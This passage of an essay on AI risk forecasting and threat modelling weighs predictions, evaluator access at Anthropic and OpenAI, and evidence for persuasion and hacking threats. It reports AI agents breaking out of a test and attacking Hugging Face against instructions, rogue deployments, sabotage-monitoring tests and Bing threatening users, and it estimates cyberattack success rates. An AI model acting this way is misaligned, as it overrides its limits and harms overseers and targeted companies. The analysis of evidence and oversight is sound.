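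Hopeful predictions have failed in similar ways. In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists in large numbers. In 2019 Elon Musk promised that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was sure the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Hinton's mistake is a reason to put somewhat less weight on his 10 to 20 percent estimate, particularly on any date attached to it.

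### Dismissals that aged badly

The sceptics have a worse record of predicting what AI would be able to do. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, whose term "criti-hype" is central to this dispute, expected an AI winter, a period when funding and interest dry up, or at least a milder decline. ChatGPT was released the next year. In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". His argument was more careful than the title, since he mainly wanted researchers to combine neural networks with symbolic methods. But anyone who took the title as a forecast would have failed to foresee the major advances that followed.

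Vinsel and Marcus were critics, and one might suspect them of wanting AI to disappoint. That explanation doesn't work for superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. In a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, they and a group of experts estimated how far AI would get. Forecasting Research's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group assigned to what actually happened:

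| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. One such surprise doesn't prove much about a forecaster's calibration (how well their confidence matches how often they are right), because events that a well-calibrated person rates at 2.3 percent should still happen about once in 43 times. Four surprises in the same direction suggest a shared mistake, though they aren't independent, because the same general progress raised all the scores.

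The superforecasters had no product to sell, but they were less accurate than many people who did. The likelihood ratio depends on a person's competence as well as their honesty, so a disinterested person who doesn't follow a subject closely may be an unreliable source.

Olympiad problems are set for school students and already have known solutions. AI has since moved on to problems that nobody had solved. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, lists two of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million reward. AI produced a computer-checked proof of one, and in November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the other, the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. As of December 2026, AI can therefore contribute to solving some of the most famous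 problems in mathematics. The company's motives hardly matter here, because other people can run the proof through a checker.

People who worry about AI have done better at predicting its abilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on 421 volunteers who made predictions for the end of 2025. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10 percent chance that AI able to do every human job would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

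| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

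The volunteers' benchmark forecasts show no sign of hype. They were too low more often than too high, and the volunteers also underestimated revenue by almost half. Their one clear exaggeration was how much the public would share their concern. The comparison with the superforecasters isn't quite fair, because the volunteers were forecasting about one year ahead, rather than the superforecasters' three, and could already see how fast models were improving.

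They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological and similar weapons to "high", which it did. That rating is OpenAI's own assessment, and the laboratory trial with 153 novices found no clear benefit from AI that summer, so the change in rating isn't the same kind of evidence as a test score.

### From capability to catastrophe

Forecasting Research found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions that had an answer and their estimates of long-term risks. In this study, being right about mathematics was no sign that someone could be trusted about extinction. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The experts did better on AI, but those questions were only part of the total. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology.

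Forecasting a catastrophe requires forecasting more than a system's abilities. A catastrophe happens only if someone misuses the system or it acts against its developers' wishes, and every attempt to stop it then fails. Knowing that a model will score 40 percent on FrontierMath does little to help predict these events.

Seymour objects to this part of the argument. He compares a language model to a thermostat and says that the "goals" researchers attribute to it are just regular patterns in its output. That may be correct as philosophy, but a faulty thermostat can burst a building's pipes without having goals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so despite instructions not to use the internet. If more capable systems regularly behave that way, the behavior will be just as dangerous whether it is called a pattern or a goal.

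Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the attack, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra had come third among the 421 forecasters, which is a good reason to read the investigation closely but not to accept the 50 percent figure. No one has seen a takeover, so nobody knows how far away one would be.

Hubinger's estimate can't be checked by waiting a few years either. If the risk of extinction is 10 percent per decade, spread evenly, the chance of surviving the first three years is about 97 percent. If the risk is 0.1 percent, the chance is 99.97 percent. Survival to 2029 would therefore improve the odds in favor of the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.03. Phillips lists earlier predictions of doom that came to nothing, from overpopulation to microscopic black holes. They show that such predictions are easy to make, but humanity's survival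 so far is almost no evidence about whether this risk is 10 percent or 0.1 percent.

Williams, who doubts that superintelligence is imminent, thinks the best sceptical arguments concern how fast and how far AI will advance, not the direction. He adds that none is decisive, so sceptics have to accept that the believers may be right. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, separates AI safety from AI doom, and much of the evidence from 2026 concerns safety. Agents that break out of tests are a problem for engineers and regulators even if extinction is very unlikely.

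Some warnings come with a date soon enough to be useful. In September 2026 Amodei said that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. The words "could be capable" make his prediction harder to disprove, and he has shares to sell, which may give him a reason to exaggerate. But by September 2027 researchers should be able to say whether any model comes close.

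## Building threat models from claims of uneven quality

A threat model is an explicit account of who or what would cause a harm, with which abilities and through which steps. Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents taking over the internet provides only part of a threat model. It includes an ability and a date, but not who would release the swarm, which computers it could reach or how the people running those computers would respond. Anyone who wants to use the warning has to fill in the missing steps with evidence of uneven quality, which may include randomized experiments for some steps and only a company's word or a guess for others.

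A modeller can use a developer's claim without believing or rejecting all of it by working through five steps:

1. State the claim so that it could turn out to be false.
2. Split the threat into ability, access, exposure, effect and defence.
3. Record the best kind of evidence available for each part.
4. Give a range for each part instead of a single number.
5. Write down what result would change the estimate, and when the estimate expires.

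Developers often make claims too vague to test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove. Altman's phrase "superhuman persuasion" was also vague, so researchers had to decide which humans to compare AI with. A usable claim names an actor, a target and a date, such as that by the end of June 2027, a criminal group without an expert hacker will use AI to take over the network of a company that has its own security team.

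In the second step, ability means what the system can do under good conditions, and access means whether the people who would misuse it can get it. Exposure is the number of people or computers it would reach. Effect is how much would change for them and for how long, and defence is what others would do to prevent or undo the harm.

If the worry is that an AI system will pursue a goal its makers didn't intend, access means the permissions it has inside the company. The modeller also has to ask whether it would try. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* sorts its evidence into means, motive and opportunity to assess whether AI agents inside the companies could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covers only the agents of those two months.

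The third step matters because a true claim can rest on bad evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found the argument inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, but the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported such automation. A modeller who recorded only that METR agreed with Anthropic would overrate the company's evidence.

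In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Arvind Narayanan says that people tend to judge AI by "pure benchmarks or pure vibes" and neglect the evidence in between, such as uplift studies. He also wants researchers to measure reliability separately from capability. Suppose an attack has 30 steps and a single failure ends it. A model that succeeds at each step 97 percent of the time completes about 40 percent of its attacks, while one that succeeds 99.5 percent of the time completes about 86 percent. The two would look almost equally capable in a test of single steps.

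Anthropic's statements about its own research show why the fourth step calls for a range. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that in a confidential version, the company put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the confidential figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was compatible with the confidential one, but a reader could easily have imagined a factor of 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

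### Persuading voters and attacking networks

The table applies the second and third steps to two threats. It rates the evidence, not the danger.

| Part | AI persuades voters | AI takes over company networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Strong: large randomized experiments | Strong: repeated takeovers of simulated networks |
| Access | Good: campaigns can download a model and train it to persuade | Mixed: testers switched off safeguards that criminals would have to get around |
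| Exposure | Weak: nobody knows how many opposing voters would talk to the chatbot | Fair: many networks are within reach, but their security varies |
| Effect | Weak: much of the change fades, and votes are harder to measure than opinions | Fair: past break-ins show what intruders can do |
| Defence | Fair: the other side can use chatbots too | Weak: no security team was watching the test network |

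The claim that one party's chatbot will change a state's margin in the 2028 presidential election shows how much the weak parts matter.

| Quantity | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift among opposing voters who talk to the chatbot | 2 points | 10 points | 5 |
| Share of all voters who are opponents and talk to it | 0.1% | 10% | 100 |
| Share of the shift that remains on election day | 3% | 40% | 13 |

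The first range comes from the experiments on real candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland, and assumes that a one-point shift in preference means a one-point shift in votes. The second range is a guess. The third range's lower end is the bottom of the interval found several months after the contest with expert persuaders, and its upper end is what remained of the effect one month after conversations with GPT-4o.

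Multiplying the three low values together, then the three high ones, and doubling each result to get the margin gives a change of between 0.0001 and 0.8 points. That range is wider than it needs to be, since three extremes seldom coincide. If each range has a 90 percent chance of containing the truth, the three quantities are independent, and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, then the combined 90 percent range is about 0.0006 to 0.16 points, with the middle at 0.01. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by about 0.009 points, so a chatbot could decide an election that close. The top of this narrower range is still below Trump's margin in Michigan in 2016.

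The top of that range is about 250 times the bottom. If researchers knew exactly how many opposing voters would talk to the chatbot, that factor would fall to 21. Knowing exactly how much of the effect lasts would reduce it to 131, and knowing the exact size of the immediate effect would reduce it only to 197. Another laboratory experiment would therefore narrow the range least, although it's probably the easiest study to run. A campaign could learn more by inviting a random half of its opponents' supporters to talk to its chatbot and surveying both halves after the election. That would measure exposure and lasting effect together.

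Evidence that a tenth of all voters had such conversations would change this estimate greatly. Even without such evidence, the estimate should not be used after the 2028 election, because people's habits with chatbots are changing. It also applies only to presidential races. The immediate effect could be several times larger on a ballot measure that voters have hardly thought about.

Exposure matters less for the claim about the criminal group, because there are plenty of companies to attack. The model's ability is also fairly well established, since GPT-6.2 Astra's results on the Zero Energy range imply a success rate of at least about 74 percent against a network that nobody is watching. It is unclear how often a security team would stop the model. If that rate is somewhere between 10 and 99 percent, the chance of taking over a given company is between 0.7 and 90 percent, even for criminals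 who have got around the safeguards.

Even the bottom of this range is worrying, because a hacker needs only one success. A chatbot that rarely changes a vote, by contrast, will have little effect on an election. With a 0.7 percent chance per company, a group that attacked 500 companies would have about a 97 percent chance of getting into at least one. The attacks would cost $84,000 in total at $168 per attempt, the median in AISI's test. This assumes the attempts are independent, which they may not be. If many companies use the same security software and it stops the first attack, it will probably stop most of the others.

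A test with active defenders would change this estimate most, but it would have to be large. If a model failed all 12 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 22 percent. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent takes about 300 failures in a row. If each run lasted 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra's successes, the defenders would be on duty for more than 4,600 hours.

Records of how quickly companies repair flaws would also help. Epoch AI expects that if models like Mythos became widely available, organisations would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. An estimate about hacking should expire within about six months, or sooner if a developer releases a clearly stronger model.

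### Assuming an ability that no model has yet

People who model how AI might escape human control usually have to assume abilities that no system has shown. This is legitimate if they state the assumption as a condition. On the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that advanced AI systems could defeat all of humanity "if (for whatever reason) they were aimed toward that goal". He also makes what he calls a "nearcasting" assumption, that such systems will appear in a world otherwise similar to today's. His argument does not imply that such systems exist or that they would have that goal. Engineers reason the same way when they calculate whether a dam would survive a larger flood than any on record.

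Warnings about a technology can exaggerate the danger when they leave out the conditions it depends on. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims that often lacked support. They use Alfred Nordmann's phrase "radical foreshortening of the conditional" to describe how such speculation can turn a possible future into something that demands action now. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that somebody builds a certain kind of system by 2030, and a 50 percent chance that the system would cause a catastrophe if built. The overall risk is 5 percent, so someone who repeats only the 50 percent figure makes the catastrophe sound ten times as likely as it is.

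Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by answering that no current model has the ability. That is a reason to lower the 10 percent, at least for the near future, but it does not affect the 50 percent.

Bareis and colleagues write that these futures can't be proved or disproved, only judged more or less plausible. That may be true of a whole scenario, but researchers can test parts of it. For example, they can instruct an AI agent to try to sabotage its work and see whether a company's monitoring catches it, rather than wait for an agent to try unprompted. Events can also turn an assumption into an observation. Since Bareis and colleagues searched for papers in September 2024, OpenAI's agents have broken out of a test and attacked another company. A threat model that marks each step as observed, tested or assumed is easy to update when that happens.

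### How much proof lawmakers should wait for

California's bill SB 1047 would have required safety tests for some AI models and made large companies legally liable. It referred to harms from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had objected that there was little scientific evidence of such harms. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted lawmakers to keep existing rules until researchers understood the marginal risk, meaning how much danger AI adds to what people can already do with computers.

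Casado's firm invests in technology companies, but the point about marginal risk is sound. Biology trials need a comparison group with only the internet for the same reason. Restrictions also have drawbacks even when the feared harm never comes, and a badly aimed one can fail to address real harms, as a ban on emotion recognition only at protests would.

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They consider three ways to arrive at such an estimate. Insurers count past accidents, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count. Astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, and nobody can check whether a forecaster who says 10 percent is better calibrated than one who says 0.1 percent.

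They are right that a law shouldn't depend on whether the probability of extinction is 10 or 0.1 percent. But being unable to estimate that probability doesn't make it zero, and a government that does nothing is also deciding under uncertainty. A threat model lets lawmakers use the steps that have evidence, such as what agents have done in tests, without first agreeing on the probability.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, answer that demanding too much evidence first can make the evidence harder to get. Companies don't have to publish what goes wrong. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Some dangers also give little warning. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes are compatible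 with a failure rate as high as 28 percent, so the record was much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed.

Casper and colleagues' main proposal depends on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, and process rules, which limit how developers go about their work, for example by making them register large models, report incidents or let outsiders assess risks. They accept that uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to delay substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because process rules produce the missing information. They list 15 such measures. They admit that the information could lead to stricter laws later, but answer that this would happen only if it persuaded lawmakers.

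Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's long campaign of delay, and point out that five of the 17 people who wrote a leading proposal for evidence-based AI policy had undisclosed industry affiliations. Those five should have disclosed them. But the comparison with tobacco is weaker evidence than it seems, because they chose cases in which the danger turned out to be real. A fair test would also count cases in which people demanded more evidence and the feared harm never appeared.

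The two sides are closer than the argument suggests. The 17 authors, who include Narayanan, asked for strong evidence only for "highly committal" policies, and they too called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring. The two sides disagree mainly about whether governments should force companies to provide the information. Companies have good reasons to keep some of it secret, and paperwork burdens a small developer more than a large one, so Casper and colleagues are too quick to call the downside negligible. But their case for process rules is strong, because most of the weaknesses in the two threat models above come from a lack of information.

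Williams defends a "responsible AI scepticism" that fits well with this approach. Sceptics of this kind accept that AI is improving quickly, and they don't dismiss current systems as fancy autocomplete or assume that human abilities are beyond any machine. They doubt three predictions: that AI will soon automate most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond human ability, and that these systems will transform the world almost at once. Williams starts from the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but thinks the chance of being wrong should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

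In a threat model, a responsible sceptic would accept the abilities that tests have confirmed and argue about when further ones will arrive. Williams reports that the length of software task AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. If that length is now one working day, it would reach a month of work in about 31 months at the slower pace and about 15 at the faster one. A sceptic and a believer who agree that AI is improving could therefore plan for dates more than a year apart.

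### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can't estimate some parts of a threat model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Anthropic therefore gave six people from METR access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, including company equipment and internal tools, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. The table compares three of the arrangements.

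| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| What the company may remove | Material in preset categories, which Anthropic applies itself | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
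| What evaluators may say about the limits | Whether Anthropic removed anything and whether findings depended on it | How removals and refusals affected conclusions | Which access OpenAI refused and how limits affected conclusions |

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that OpenAI can't ask Apollo Research to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. But Apollo can't include what it learns by talking to employees in its reports unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will also receive the full findings, a useful protection described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

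These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complained that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

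In its work at Anthropic, METR found that the company's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, probably mostly because of AI's own contribution. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic did not change METR's highest-level conclusions about risk.

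An earlier review shows the trade-off between access and openness. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could veto publication but removed nothing. With deeper access, METR learned more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret, so readers have to take more on trust. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had argued in September that readers should be able to examine the evidence and draw their own conclusions. Seeing the evidence would also let them judge the evaluators.

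Lawmakers have the same problem. Anthropic refused to give the full report to a committee of the British House of Commons. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), a letter from the committee's chair, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Trade secrets are a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a weak reason to withhold it from a committee that will keep it confidential.

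Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few people, can lose its access whenever Anthropic chooses, and is too close to the company. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These weaknesses would be serious in a regulator, but they matter less when METR is used as a source of evidence, and it has publicly contradicted Anthropic about its evidence and its early warning threshold. A threat modeller can give METR's conclusions considerably more weight than Anthropic's, while noting that the public hasn't seen most of the evidence.

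Better reporting would help even where access is limited. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, warns that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare, and that a weaker model can outperform a stronger one if it has a better harness, the software that lets it use tools and carry out tasks. Transluce will describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Reports should also give the exact version of the model, the harness, whether safeguards were on, the number of attempts and any errors in the setup. According to Epoch AI, some people thought Mythos was no better than GPT-5.5 because they were looking at results from an early, weaker version.

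### How companies classify persuasion

OpenAI used to track persuasion as one of four main categories of risk. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion and "low" for the other three. The highest rating, "critical", was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it tracks. It said it would handle the risk by setting rules for its models and users, including limits on political campaigning, and by investigating misuse.

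By contrast, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its own framework that September. The category covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm.

OpenAI made its decision eight months before the largest experiment showing that chatbots persuade well came out, and the decision wasn't a finding that they persuade poorly. It is defensible if the framework is meant for sudden or irreversible catastrophes, since the likely effect on a presidential election is small and much of it fades. But usage rules don't stop a campaign that trains an open model, and a company that stops tracking an ability may be slower than others to notice improvements in it. DeepMind's category has the advantage of including harm as well as ability, but this makes it harder to test, because a laboratory result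 can't show how many people a manipulative chatbot would reach.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also requires companies that sign its safety chapter to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed the code, so it took on that duty three months after dropping persuasion from its own list.

The February 2026 International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, found that in experiments AI-generated content could change beliefs as effectively as human writing. It also found that people were using AI for manipulation in the real world, but not yet widely. The experiments with elite debaters have since superseded the first finding. The second concerns exposure, so updating it would improve the election estimate more than another contest between chatbots and debaters would.
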